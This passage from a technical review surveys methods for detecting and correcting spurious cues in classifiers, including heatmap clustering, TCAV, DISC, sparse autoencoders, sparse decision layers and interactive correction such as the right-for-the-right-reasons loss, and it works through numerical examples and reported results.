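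Even with a suitable layer, the researchers had to try different numbers of eigenvectors, ways of preprocessing the maps and settings for the two-dimensional plots. Automatic clustering almost never produced usable groups, perhaps because the groups differed so much in size, and drawing boundaries on the plots by hand worked better. One plotting method, UMAP, tended to split the largest group into several parts, which could suggest strategies that don't exist. Good clusters seemed to depend on whether the heatmaps were consistent within a group and different between groups, and clear heatmaps did not guarantee good clusters.

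The researchers knew which cue they were looking for, so they could recognise a good result. They doubt that someone without this knowledge would arrive at the same clusters. Other researchers have used planted cues to test whether people who see explanations notice a fault they don't already suspect.

Some clusters that did not match the intended cue may have revealed other spurious correlations. In microscope images of tissue, the researchers were looking for a difference in colour between two hospitals, but SpRAy grouped the images by a black bar that covered part of a few of them. In their sample, the bar appeared only on healthy tissue. In pictures of blond and dark-haired people, they were looking for gender, but SpRAy grouped the images by background colour, which suggests that the background was also correlated with hair colour. The researchers had no labels for the bar or the background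 colour and did not test whether changing either would alter the model's predictions.

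## Finding and testing concepts inside the model

Heatmaps cannot localise a cue that fills the whole image, but researchers can use concept methods to look for it inside the model. In *Navigating Neural Space*, Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) raised the brightness of 20% of the hand X-rays in one age group, then trained networks on the altered dataset to estimate bone age. A concept is a property that a person can recognise, such as brightness, stripes or grass. A model may represent a concept as a direction in its embedding space, a single unit or a learned feature.

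A heatmap highlights a region as a whole, whereas a concept method can score the region's properties separately. *Discover and Cure* (Wu, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a dog that a model mistakes for a cat. The highlighted region could matter because it is white, because it is wrinkled or because it contains a pillow. Concept methods can also score a property over a whole class, so people don't have to read hundreds of heatmaps one at a time.

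### Concept activation vectors and the TCAV score

The best-known method is testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV), which Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*. The user first collects images that show a concept, such as grass, and a set of random images. The network turns them into embeddings at a chosen layer, and a linear classifier learns to separate the two sets. The concept activation vector (CAV) is the direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary, pointing towards the embeddings of the grass images.

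The next step measures how the score for a class changes when an image's embedding moves slightly in that direction. If $f(x)$ is the embedding of image $x$, $h_k$ turns an embedding into the score for class $k$, and $v_C$ is a CAV of length 1, the sensitivity to concept $C$ is

$$S_{C,k}(x) = \nabla h_k(f(x)) \cdot v_C .$$

The TCAV score is the share of the class's images for which this sensitivity is positive:

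$$\mathrm{TCAV}_{C,k} = \frac{|\{x \in X_k : S_{C,k}(x) > 0\}|}{|X_k|}.$$

Suppose the embedding has only two numbers and the CAV for "grass" is (0.8, 0.6). For four photographs of cows, the calculation might look like this:

| Photograph | Gradient of the "cow" score | Sensitivity to "grass" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (4, 1) | 3.8 |
| 2 | (2, −1) | 1.0 |
| 3 | (0.1, 0) | 0.08 |
| 4 | (−1, 1) | −0.2 |

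Three of the four sensitivities are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.75. The third photograph counts as much as the first, although grass hardly affects it. A high score therefore means that the concept pushes most images towards the class, though perhaps only slightly.

Any collection of images yields a CAV, even a meaningless collection. To guard against this, Kim and colleagues repeat the procedure with different random images, typically 500 times, and keep a concept only if its scores differ significantly from 0.5. This test removed "dotted", which had a high score for zebras in one layer of a network.

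In two widely used image classifiers, the method confirmed that red matters for fire engines and stripes for zebras. It also found that the concept "female" was highly relevant to the class "apron", and that of the concepts tested for dumbbells, arms mattered most. The dumbbell test needed only 30 pictures of each concept from a search engine.

Kim and colleagues tested TCAV scores on networks whose reliance on a concept they could measure independently. They wrote captions on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, and trained four networks on versions in which different proportions of the captions were wrong. A network that relies on the captions should do badly on pictures without them. By this measure, all four networks recognised cabs mainly from the picture, but some relied on the caption for cucumbers. The TCAV scores followed the same pattern, which is good evidence that TCAV can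 rank two concepts that somebody already has in mind. Fifty people who saw heatmaps from two of the networks identified whether the picture or the caption mattered more only 52% of the time, about the same as guessing. Other researchers have since tested TCAV with users who did not know which fault to expect.

TCAV needs a concept to start from, which limits its use for finding unknown cues. For example, someone would have to suspect that a metal token at the edge of an X-ray matters before collecting example images of it. The method can still produce small surprises. When Kim and colleagues sorted pictures of stripes by their similarity to a CAV for "CEO", the top three showed pinstripes. But this shows what the example images of CEOs have in common, not what the model uses to classify images.

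### Getting the direction right

A person using a CAV wants the direction in which the concept moves an embedding. The classifier that produces the CAV is trained to separate the two sets of images, and the direction that separates them best may differ from the one the person wants. Pahde and colleagues show that distractors, their term for everything unrelated to the concept, can turn the vector away from the concept.

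For example, suppose a concept adds 1 to the first number of an embedding and leaves the second alone, while unrelated noise adds $\varepsilon$ to both. Images with the concept have the embedding $(1+\varepsilon, \varepsilon)$, and images without it have $(\varepsilon, \varepsilon)$. The classifier can separate them perfectly by subtracting the second number from the first, which cancels the noise. Its vector then points along (1, −1), while the concept points along (1, 0).

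If the gradient of the network's score is (0, −3), the score depends only on the second number, and its true sensitivity to the concept is zero. But its sensitivity along the classifier's vector is about 2.1 for every image, so the TCAV score is 1, which would wrongly indicate that the network relies strongly on the concept.

Pahde and colleagues propose a pattern-based CAV instead. It fits the embeddings $a(x)$ to the concept labels $t$, rather than the labels to the embeddings:

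$$h = \frac{\mathrm{cov}[a(x),\, t]}{\sigma_t^2}.$$

For a concept that is either present or absent, the pattern-based vector points from the average embedding without the concept to the average embedding with it. In the example, the noise has the same average in both sets, so it cancels, leaving (1, 0). This vector needs no tuning and, unlike the usual one, keeps the concept's direction when someone rescales the features.

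To test this on networks, they generated pictures of birds in ten classes, each defined by a single part, such as a wing or a beak. The other parts were random, so a network had to use the defining part. With two of three architectures, the pattern-based vectors gave the strongest possible TCAV results and the classifiers' vectors gave weaker ones. With the third, every vector gave the strongest possible result.

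Their results on correcting models were less consistent. They added timestamps to 1% of the melanoma pictures in a skin-cancer collection, then trained networks not to use the timestamp's direction. One network's accuracy on images with the timestamp rose from 54% to 73% with the pattern-based vector, and to 60% with the best of the classifiers' vectors. But the pattern-based correction also lowered accuracy on clean images from 84% to 76%, a much larger drop than the other vectors caused. For the bright hand X-rays, the best of the classifiers' vectors raised the same network's accuracy to 74%, compared with 67% for the pattern-based one. So the pattern-based vector usually estimates a concept's direction better, but it doesn't always correct the model better.

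Sensitivity also doesn't show whether a model needs a concept. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) tests this by erasing concepts from an image's embedding. If erasing a concept changes the prediction, the concept was necessary. Testing one concept at a time can mislead. If a model answers "cow" whenever it detects either grass or horns, erasing only one won't change its answer for a picture with both. Canizales and colleagues therefore search for the smallest sets of concepts whose erasure changes the answer, and for the smallest sets that preserve the answer when everything else is erased.

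The concept "harbour" alone was enough to preserve the model's answer for some correctly classified ships, as was "forest" for some deer, so both look like cues. CLIP produced the concept vectors from text descriptions, which removed the need to collect example images but still required someone to write the vocabulary. Erasing one concept may weaken others, which makes it harder to tell which of them the model needed.

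### DISC: searching a bank of concepts

Wu and colleagues get closer to discovery with DISC ("Discover and Cure"), which tests many concepts at once. They listed 224 concepts in six categories, had an image generator make 200 pictures of each, and represented each concept in the model with a CAV. They then look for concepts whose link to a class is unstable, that is, strong in some parts of the data and weak in others, because cues tend to have this property.

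DISC first trains a network normally and clusters each class by the network's embeddings and predictions. Combining one cluster from each class gives several "environments". One might contain mostly indoor photographs and another mostly outdoor ones. In each environment $j$, the method calculates the gradient $M_j$ of the loss with respect to the last layer's weights, which shows how that environment alone would change the model. The product $v_i \cdot M_j^{\top}$ measures how strongly the environment ties concept $i$ to each class. For the class $y_i$ that the concept is tied to most strongly, the concept's sensitivity is the variance over the $k$ environments:

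$$S_i = \mathrm{Var}\big(\{(v_i \cdot M_j^{\top})_{y_i} : j = 1,\dots,k\}\big).$$

If "grass" had values of 0.9, 0.1 and −0.4 for cows in three environments, its sensitivity would be about 0.29. If "horns" had values of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.4, its sensitivity would be only about 0.007, so DISC would treat grass as suspicious. As training continues, DISC blends pictures of a suspicious concept into images of the other classes, such as beds into pictures of dogs, so that the concept no longer predicts one class.

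On MetaShift's photographs of cats and dogs, DISC reached a worst-group accuracy of 73.5%, compared with 62.1% for ordinary training and 66.0% for group DRO. On Waterbirds it reached 88.7%, slightly below group DRO's 90.6%. For Waterbirds, Wu and colleagues also gave extra weight to the rare groups, which required knowing what those groups were. On a difficult set of skin images with seven cues, DISC raised the average AUC from 0.36 to 0.55, which was the best result of the 13 methods they compared but only a little better than guessing.

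For the skin images, the three most sensitive concepts in the bank were "dotted", "stripes" and "stained". The bank had no concepts named for gel bubbles, rulers or ink, which were three of the cues most strongly linked to the diagnosis. Someone who saw "stripes" on the list might work out that it stood for ruler markings, especially after looking at the images.

Wu and colleagues tested this kind of substitution by deleting concepts from the bank. For cats, deleting "bed" and "sofa" changed the three most suspicious concepts from "wrinkle", "bed" and "curtain" to "fireplace", "bedrooms" and "paisley". For landbirds, deleting "bamboo" and "forest" changed them from "bamboo", "forests" and "flowerpot" to "canopy", "ground" and "plant". Worst-group accuracy fell by less than one percentage point in both cases. The result is encouraging, but "bedrooms" and "canopy" are close in meaning to the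 deleted words, and a bank of 224 everyday concepts may contain nothing that close to a metal token on an X-ray.

Like clustering, DISC cannot identify a spurious cue that is perfectly correlated with the label, such as a bed in every picture of a cat. A relevant concept can also look like a spurious cue if its link to the class is unstable. For example, horns might help identify an animal photographed from the front but be invisible from behind.

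### Concepts without names

Other methods don't use the bank and instead use an algorithm to break the model's embeddings into concepts. A person looks at the images that activate a concept only after the method has ranked that concept as suspicious.

*Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (2026) ranks concepts by what happens to them when the model's mistakes are corrected. For each misclassified example, the method takes one small gradient step that improves the prediction and records which concepts switch on or off. In the cow example, the ideal pattern for the class "cow" would be:

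| Concept | Cow on sand, missed by the model | Camel on grass, called a cow |
|---|---|---|
| Grass | Switches on | Switches off |
| Shape of a cow | Was already on | Was already off |

The model missed the cow on sand because there was no grass, so adding grass corrects the error. It mistook the camel for a cow because there was grass, so removing the grass corrects that error. Neither correction needs to add or remove the shape of a cow, which is already present in the first picture and absent from the second. A concept gets a high bias score if correcting missed examples consistently adds it and correcting false alarms consistently removes it.

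The method needs the correct answers but no labels for the cue. Like slice discovery, it depends on the model making enough mistakes, in this case in both directions.

*"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) uses a signal that doesn't depend on mistakes. It builds a circuit for a vision transformer, a common kind of image network, in which each link between two concepts has a weight. It then measures how often each concept is active in images of a class, and flags as suspicious those that have a high weight but are rarely active, because the model relies on them more than their frequency seems to justify. For an ImageNet model, this picked out "graffiti" for freight cars and "bird feeder" for hummingbirds.

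*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) had already listed both cues, along with eucalyptus for koalas, jets of water for fireboats and tennis courts or players for rackets. The researchers had picked out one cue by hand in the circuit for each of seven classes. The later work automates that step. Recovering two known cues is a reasonable first check, but it gives little indication of how many false candidates a search over all 1,000 classes would produce.

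Low co-occurrence is also better at revealing some spurious cues than others. It would work well for the source tag, which appeared on only a fifth of the horse pictures. Grass appears with 98% of the cows, so in that collection it would look as legitimate as a cow's shape. The paper's definition avoids this problem by referring to co-occurrence in an unbiased environment, but someone who doesn't know the cue can't be sure their images are unbiased.

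### What crowd workers found in sparse decision layers

A typical classifier ends with a layer that adds up thousands of features for each class, far too many for anyone to read. Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021), in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, replaced this layer with one that uses as few features as possible. For a simple regression with $N$ examples, feature values $X$, targets $y$ and weights $\beta$, the fitting procedure minimises

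$$\frac{1}{2N}\lVert X\beta + \beta_0 - y\rVert_2^2 + \lambda\left(\frac{1-\alpha}{2}\lVert\beta\rVert_2^2 + \alpha\lVert\beta\rVert_1\right).$$

The last term penalizes the absolute size of every weight, which drives most weights to exactly zero. On ImageNet, using 20 to 30 features per class instead of 2,048 reduced accuracy only from 74.0% to 72.2%.

Reading the largest weights of the original layer would be less reliable. That layer scored 58.5% with only its ten most important features per class and 55.2% with all the others, so much of what it used was outside the top ten. The sparse layer scored 69.8% with its top ten and 10.8% without them.

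Wong and colleagues then asked crowd workers what activated the features. For each feature, a worker saw three strongly activating images from each of two classes. Using two classes matters because images of a single class have many things in common, only some of which activate the feature. The worker said whether the images shared a pattern, described it in free text, and judged for each class whether the pattern belonged to the object or its surroundings. Wong and colleagues counted patterns in the surroundings as spurious.

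Workers identified a shared pattern in 20% more cases with the sparse layer than with the original. They described the pattern for ballplayers as "chainlink fence" and the one for snorkels as "water". When the researchers added these patterns to other pictures, the sparse model's prediction changed to "ballplayer" or "snorkel", and in some cases so did the original model's. This procedure comes close to the whole task of discovery, because the workers had no list of cues and the edited pictures tested whether the models relied on the patterns they found. Its weak point is the rule for judging patterns. Someone applying it might count a copyright tag as surroundings, but would accept an irrelevant mark on the object itself and reject surroundings that are useful for the task.

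The language example contradicted the assumption that retraining had removed a classifier's bias. An earlier classifier of toxic comments had treated mentions of nationalities, religions and sexual identities as signs of toxicity, so its developers trained a new version to correct this. In the new version's sparse layer, such words no longer appeared as evidence for toxicity, but they made up 43% of the words displayed for the features that counted against toxicity.

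Wong and colleagues confirmed the reversal by adding the word "christianity" to the end of toxic sentences that the model had classified correctly. The sparse model changed its answer to "non-toxic" 74.4% of the time, and the original model did so 62.2% of the time on the same sentences, so the new layer did not cause the fault. The developers already knew that identity words were a problem, but nobody had to suspect the opposite bias to find it.

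### Sparse autoencoders

The features in these layers come from the network, and a single unit often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder tries to untangle them. It is a small network that rewrites a model's activations as a few active features out of a large dictionary. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, describe a common version. For an activation vector $x$, it computes

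$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{TopK}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}(x - b_{\mathrm{pre}}) + b_{\mathrm{enc}})\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,z + b_{\mathrm{dec}} .$$

TopK keeps the $K$ largest values and sets the rest to zero, and ReLU sets any negative values to zero. Training makes the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ as close to $x$ as possible. A photograph of a cow on grass might activate one feature for grass, one for cows and a few others, while thousands stay at zero. A language model can propose a description of a feature by comparing texts that activate it strongly with texts that don't.

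Peng and colleagues argue that sparse autoencoders are better suited to finding unknown concepts than to working with known ones. The best evidence they report on known concepts comes from Kantamneni and colleagues, who trained classifiers for 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player. Classifiers using the autoencoder's features did no better than those using the language model's activations directly, even when labels were scarce or noisy. Peng and colleagues expect this because the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations cannot contain more information about a text than the activations themselves.

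But someone has to think of basketball players before training a classifier to detect them. An autoencoder produces a list of candidate features without anyone choosing a concept first, and a person can then search the list for features that predict the label. Researchers have used such lists to find features that predict engagement with news headlines and the party of a speaker in Congress. Peng and colleagues propose the same approach for finding spurious correlations in medical models. This is an advantage over classifiers, but the fair comparison for discovery is with other methods that produce a list, and some of those are much simpler.

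Nagilla, Manta and colleagues (2026) made that comparison in *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*. They collected 2,000 pieces of step-by-step reasoning from reinforcement learning, where a model's answers earn numerical rewards. Half had high rewards and half had low ones. They then trained an autoencoder with 16,384 features on the activations these texts produced in Llama-3.1-8B, an open language model. A selected subset of features separated the two halves cleanly, with a silhouette score of 0.79. This score runs from −1 to 1 and is high when points lie much closer to their own group than to the other.

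Much of the difference between the high-reward half and the other half was whether the solution was complete, so these features may not be signs of good reasoning. A simple classifier based on words and short phrases also separated the halves, with an AUC of 0.75 on texts held out from training. The phrases that most strongly indicated a high reward included "boxed" and "final answer". Of the high-reward texts, 99% had a boxed answer, compared with 69% of the others, and the high-reward texts were typically more than twice as long. Length, the presence of a boxed answer and whether the reasoning section was properly closed gave an AUC of 0.70 alone.

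The plain text classifier exposed this cue more directly than the autoencoder did. The two autoencoder features that Nagilla and colleagues interpreted responded to mathematical symbols and to words such as "formula" and "remember", neither of which clearly indicates unfinished answers. The silhouette score was high in large part because they chose the features that separated the halves and then measured the separation on the same texts. With all the features, the score was 0.005. A general-purpose autoencoder for the same model, trained on ordinary text, did not separate the halves at all. These are single runs on a small dataset, and they show that the data contains a cue without showing that a model relies on it, but they are still a good reason to try the simple classifier first.

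Work on reward models, which learn to score answers as people would, has a similar gap. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) traces unstable judgements to over-reliance on unstable features and uses a pattern among autoencoder features to detect them. *SteerRM* (2026) finds features for formatting by comparing pairs of answers written in different formats, then suppresses those features when the model is used. Someone has to suspect formatting first, so the approach is closer to TCAV than to a discovery method.

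*UNMASK* (2026) searches for cues without needing access to the model's internals. It tests which measurable properties of a text, such as its length or the number of items in a list, correlate with the label. On RewardBench2, a collection of human preferences between answers, it recovered the known links with length and formatting without targeting them. In one of the collection's six parts, none of 95 candidate properties passed the test. This could mean that there is no cue, or that the cue is not among the properties UNMASK can express. A sparse autoencoder might find a cue that UNMASK cannot express, which is the best remaining argument for using one.

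### When the cue and the relevant feature merge

Spurious correlations are also difficult for an autoencoder, because the cue and the relevant feature occur together. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, found that an autoencoder merges parts of correlated features if its dictionary is smaller than the number of features in the model. They observed this in small artificial models and in autoencoders trained on language models. The reconstruction loss causes the merging, which gets worse as the dictionary shrinks.

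The cow and camel photographs show why. Suppose a model's activations contain one number for "cow" and one for "grass", each 1 if present and 0 if absent. An autoencoder with room for a single feature can also add a constant to every reconstruction. The total squared error over 1,000 photographs, ignoring any penalty for active features, depends on what the feature represents:

| What the feature represents | 98% of animals on their usual background | Half on each background |
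|---|---|---|
| Cow only | 250 | 250 |
| Cow and grass equally | 10 | 250 |

Merging brings no benefit when the backgrounds are balanced, but when nearly all the cows stand on grass, the merged feature is 25 times better by this measure. A person who looked at the images that activate it most would see cows on grass and might well call it "cow". They would then miss the grass cue even though it is visible in the images, and deleting the feature would remove the animal along with the background.

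A dictionary with room for both features could reconstruct these activations perfectly. But real models have an unknown number of features. Chanin and colleagues consider it almost certain that autoencoders for large language models are too small and that the features they represent are correlated. They propose a modified design to reduce the problem. An undersized autoencoder gains more from merging features when the spurious correlation is stronger, so the method is likely to work least well on the most important cues.

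### Concepts that change with the layer, the examples and the seed

For a related reason, CAVs can mix concepts, a problem that *Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024) calls entanglement. If the example images for "striped" are often red, the vector may represent both properties, and a high TCAV score for stripes may come from the colour. Someone testing for grass should therefore use example pictures without cows. In a test on skin-cancer images, entangled concepts made the results impossible to interpret. The choice of images without the concept also changed what a vector meant.

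Results also depend on which layer is tested. Kim and colleagues found that classifiers could pick out colours throughout a network, but identified objects and people more accurately in the later layers. Nicolson and colleagues argue that vectors for the same concept in two layers generally don't have the same effect on the model, so a score from one layer applies only to that layer. They recommend testing several layers.

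They also found that a vector can depend on position and represent, for example, stripes on the left of an image. This is a problem when testing for stripes in general, but it could be useful for a cue with a fixed place, such as the tag in the corner of the horse pictures.

Sparse autoencoders don't require anyone to choose example images, but the features they learn depend on chance. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders on the same model and data, changing only the random initial weights. Each autoencoder learned a dictionary of about 131,000 features, and only 30% of the features were shared. The TopK design was more affected than an older one that penalises the total size of the features. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up a model's activations, not a complete list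 of what the model uses. A search through one dictionary might therefore miss a cue that a second one contains.

Some concepts are also more reliable than others within the same explanation. In *ConceptSMILE*, Mollapour, Dehghani and colleagues (2026) altered regions of retinal photographs and recorded how the detected concepts changed. A system based on outlining structures was better at locating concepts, while one based on a vision-language model gave more faithful results for blood vessels and was more stable under some kinds of image damage. Checking one concept therefore doesn't establish that the others are reliable. Editing the input, as Wong and colleagues did with "christianity", tests each suspected cue without depending on a layer, a set of example images or a dictionary.

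## Letting people correct what the model relies on

The crowd workers saw that a network recognised ballplayers partly by chain-link fences, but they could only describe the fault and had no way to fix it. In interactive debugging, the person who recognises a cue also marks it for removal and then examines the corrected model.

Inspecting the model again after a correction matters because a strong cue can hide a weaker one. Suppose a model scores photographs by $4b + 2t + a$, where $b$ measures grass, $t$ a photographer's tag and $a$ the animal. If all three equal 1, the grass supplies 57% of the score, and a person who inspects the model only once might report the grass and never notice the tag. After someone removes the grass term, the tag supplies 67% of the remaining score. A second inspection is also useful because a retrained network is less predictable than this sum and may rely more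 on the animal, the tag or something else.

*Explanation-Based Human Debugging of NLP Models* (Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni, 2021) describes the work on text models as a cycle of showing people explanations, collecting their feedback and updating the model. The feedback can concern a single prediction or a feature that the model uses across its predictions, and this choice largely determines how much work a correction takes.

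### Correcting one explanation at a time

Teso and Kersting (2018), in *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?*, introduced explanatory interactive learning. Their method, CAIPI, starts with a model trained on a few labelled examples and a pool of unlabelled ones, and repeats four steps:

1. Choose an informative example from the pool, such as one about which the model is uncertain.
2. Predict its label and explain the prediction.
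3. Show both to a person, who corrects whatever is wrong.
4. Add the example and the corrections to the training data, and retrain.

The explanations come from LIME, which removes different parts of an example, records how the prediction changes, and fits a simple linear model to the results. The linear model's weights show which parts mattered to the prediction.

If the prediction is wrong, the person supplies the right label and CAIPI ignores the explanation. If the prediction and the explanation are both right, nothing needs correcting. The new case is a prediction that is right for the wrong reasons, such as "cow" because of the grass. The person then marks the parts that should not have counted, and CAIPI turns each mark into counterexamples, which are copies of the example with the marked part changed and the same label. Unlike a counterfactual example, a counterexample doesn't have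 to flip the prediction.

The way the program changes the marked part affects how many images remain cue-aligned. In the dataset of 1,000 cows and camels, 98% of the images are cue-aligned. Suppose a person marks the background in every image, and the program adds one copy of each with a random background. About half the copies are then aligned, so the aligned share falls to 74%. With five random copies of each image, it falls to 58%. A single copy with the opposite background would lower it to exactly 50%, because every aligned image would have a conflicting copy.

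Teso and Kersting tested the idea on small pictures of clothing from ten classes. They put a 4-by-4-pixel patch in a corner of every image. Its shade matched the class in the training images and was random in the test images. A network trained without corrections was 97% accurate on the training images and 48% on the test images. One counterexample per training image raised the test accuracy to 82%, and three raised it to 85%.

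Feedback of this kind can also supply information that the labels lack. In another test, the images were grids of 25 coloured pixels, and two rules fitted every label equally well, so more labels could not distinguish them. One rule was that the four corners had the same colour, and the other was that the three middle pixels of the top row had different colours. Corrections steered one classifier towards whichever rule the simulated user had in mind, but had little effect on another that was poorly suited to rules involving few pixels. Being able to add this information is an important advantage over clustering, which needs the data to contain some exceptions to the spurious correlation.

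The loop depends on people objecting when the model gives a correct answer but a bad explanation. Teso and Kersting showed 17 students a simulated learner that classified tiny black-and-white images, making the same predictions in all three sessions. Without explanations, 35% of the students believed that the system had learned the correct rule. That rose to 65% when the explanations came to match the rule and fell to 12% when they never did. In *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons*, Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues (2020) redesigned the study for 106 people and again found that wrong explanations lowered trust even when the predictions were correct. But the participants in both studies knew the rule in advance, so they only had to compare the explanation with it.

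### Penalising the wrong reasons

Counterexamples work with any model. If the model is a neural network, a person's marks can instead enter the training objective directly. Ross and colleagues proposed this in 2017 as the "right for the right reasons" loss. In the version that Schramowski and colleagues use, training minimises

$$-\sum_{n,k} c_k\, y_{nk}\log \hat y_{nk} \;+\; \lambda_1 \sum_{n,d}\Big(A_{nd}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial h_{nd}}\sum_k c_k\log\hat y_{nk}\Big)^2 \;+\; \lambda_2\sum_i\theta_i^2 .$$

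The first term is the usual error on the labels, where $y_{nk}$ is 1 if example $n$ belongs to class $k$, $\hat y_{nk}$ is the predicted probability, and $c_k$ adjusts for classes of different sizes. The last term penalizes large weights $\theta_i$. The middle term contains the person's feedback. The mask $A_{nd}$ is 1 where the person has marked position $d$ as irrelevant and 0 elsewhere, so the term grows if the prediction is sensitive to the marked positions. Ross and colleagues measured that sensitivity at the pixels. Schramowski and colleagues mostly measured it at the last convolutional layer, $h$, which Grad-CAM also uses to produce its heatmaps.

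A small example shows what the middle term adds. One model scores a photograph as $4b + a$ and another as $5a$, and each converts its score $s$ into a probability of "cow", $p = 1/(1+e^{-s})$. For a cow on grass with $b = a = 1$, both models give a score of 5 and a probability of 99.3%. The error on the label is 0.007 for each, so ordinary training does not favor either model. Now a person marks the background, $b$. With two classes of equal weight, the derivative with respect to $b$ is $(1-2p)$ times the weight on $b$. The penalty is the square of this derivative, which is $(0.987 \times 4)^2$, or about 15.6, for the first model and zero for the second.

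The setting $\lambda_1$ controls how much this penalty counts. Ross and colleagues advise choosing it so that the first two terms have similar sizes, which here would mean a value of about 0.0004. In the two-class case, the derivative is zero when $p$ is 50%, however large the weight on the background, so images about which the model is undecided contribute nothing to the penalty.

On the clothing pictures, the version that penalises pixels reached 85% accuracy on the test images, the same as training with counterexamples. Schramowski and colleagues also applied the loss to the source tag on the horse pictures, using five classes from Pascal VOC. After users gave feedback on the tag's location, the network's heatmaps no longer highlighted it. Test accuracy fell from 78% to 73%, but this drop is hard to interpret because the tag also helps classify the test images, so ignoring it can lower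 accuracy.

### The sugar beet leaves

The best example of the whole cycle uses a real dataset where nobody had planted a cue. Schramowski and colleagues photographed discs cut from healthy sugar beet leaves and from leaves infected with a fungus that causes leaf spots. They used an ordinary colour camera and a hyperspectral one, which records many more wavelengths. Only about half of the infected samples had visible spots, yet a network trained on the hyperspectral images was 99% accurate, averaged over the two classes.

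The researchers found this suspicious and clustered the network's heatmaps, as SpRAy does. The network used large areas of the leaf for healthy samples, but for infected ones it used the agar, the nutrient gel on which the discs lay, even when spots were visible. Measurements confirmed that the agar under infected leaves reflected light differently.

A plant biologist decided that the background was never a valid reason for a classification, which was enough to define a mask for every image. The researchers retrained the network with the penalty and clustered the heatmaps again. The network now used only the leaf, and for infected samples it often focused on the spots it had previously ignored. Accuracy fell to 95%, but the network could still classify samples without visible symptoms.

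No images without the cue were available for a test, so the researchers replaced the agar in the test images with a uniform value. The result depended on the value:

| Replacement for the agar | Original network | Corrected network |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the areas outside the leaf | 81% | 87% |
| Average of the full image | 50% | 82% |

The corrected network did better both times. The size of the gain is uncertain because a flat background is unlike anything in the training images.

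The network trained on ordinary colour images was harder to correct. Its accuracy fell from 89% to 87%, and no setting the researchers tried made it fully ignore the background. They attribute this to the lack of an alternative cue, because the hyperspectral network relied mainly on wavelengths that a colour camera doesn't record. Forbidding a cue works only if the data also contain a relevant feature that the network can learn.

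### Letting a teacher label counterfactuals

With counterfactual knowledge distillation, a person only needs to be able to do the task and doesn't have to point at the cue, as they would with a mask. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* describes a method that starts with a biased model, the student, and an unbiased teacher, ideally a human expert. An image generator alters each image until the student's prediction flips. The teacher then says which class the altered image belongs to.

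If the teacher agrees that the class has changed, the counterfactual is true, and the method discards it. If the teacher thinks the class is still the same, the counterfactual is false, which means something irrelevant changed the student's prediction. The method adds the false counterfactual to the training data with its original label and retrains the student.

If the student model uses only the background, the generator flips its answer for a cow on grass by turning the grass into sand. The student now answers "camel", but the teacher still labels the image a cow, so the dataset gains a cow on sand. If this happens for all 980 aligned images, the two conflicting groups grow from 10 images each to 500 each, and the background no longer predicts the animal. True counterfactuals would help less. Turning the cow into a camel would flip this student's answer only if the background changed too,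 and the resulting camel on sand would join a group that is already large.

The teacher does not have to name or even notice the cue. A radiologist could reject an altered X-ray because the lungs still look healthy, without noticing that a metal token had moved. For an unknown cue, this is the most attractive property of any method in this section. According to earlier experiments that the study cites, the method also works when the correlation is perfect, because the generator can create the exceptions missing from the data. Each counterfactual of an image can change a different feature, so the method can in principle correct several cues at once.

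To measure progress without group labels, the method uses feedback accuracy:

$$\text{feedback accuracy} = \frac{\text{number of true counterfactuals}}{\text{number of all counterfactuals}} .$$

In the example, the score starts at 0% for the 980 aligned images and would rise to 80% if only 196 of their counterfactuals were false in the next round. It approaches 100% as the student's decisions come to match the teacher's. However, it covers only the changes that the generator makes. If the generator cannot draw the token, no counterfactual will involve it, and the score could be high while the student still relies on the token.

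In the *Reproducibility study*, the teacher was a second network trained on balanced data. The researchers generated four counterfactuals for every training and validation image, which came to 4,000 for most of their datasets. Judging them at five seconds each would take a person more than five and a half hours. The number grows with more than two classes, because each counterfactual covers only one change of class.

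*Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) also uses a network as the teacher in most experiments, but adds a human teacher in some. The person sees the original and altered images side by side and keeps or discards the altered one. A third teacher is a formula that uses a mask of the relevant features to check whether the change falls mostly inside or outside them. As a control, the paper also includes a teacher that keeps or discards images at random, because extra training images can improve a model even if nobody has judged them.

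### Switching off features of a text classifier

Giving feedback on whole features takes fewer judgements. FIND (Lertvittayakumjorn et al., 2020) lets people do this for text classifiers. A convolutional text classifier turns a document into a short list of feature values $f$, each of which responds to certain words and phrases. FIND uses layer-wise relevance propagation to identify the words that activate each feature across the training texts, and displays them as a word cloud. People use the cloud to decide whether the feature is relevant to the task.

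To disable a feature, FIND puts a mask $Q$ over the weights $W$ of the last layer:

$$p = \mathrm{softmax}\big((W \odot Q)\,f + b\big).$$

The symbol $\odot$ multiplies the two tables entry by entry. Every entry of $Q$ starts at 1, and changing an entry to 0 disconnects a feature from a class. Suppose a classifier distinguishes nurses from surgeons, and one feature's word cloud shows mostly "she" and "her". If the feature has a value of 1.5 and weights of 2 for "nurse" and −2 for "surgeon", it adds 3 to the nurse score and subtracts 3 from the surgeon score. With zeros in its column of $Q$, it contributes nothing to either score. FIND then fine-tunes the last layer, keeping the zeros in place, so that the remaining features can compensate for the disconnected one.

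Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues found that people could use FIND to improve classifiers trained on biased data and classifiers whose training texts differed from the test texts. A classifier with 30 features needs only 30 judgements, whatever the number of documents. But a single feature may respond to both "she" and "hospital", and disabling it to remove the gender cue also removes the relevant evidence from "hospital".

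### Forgetting image prototypes

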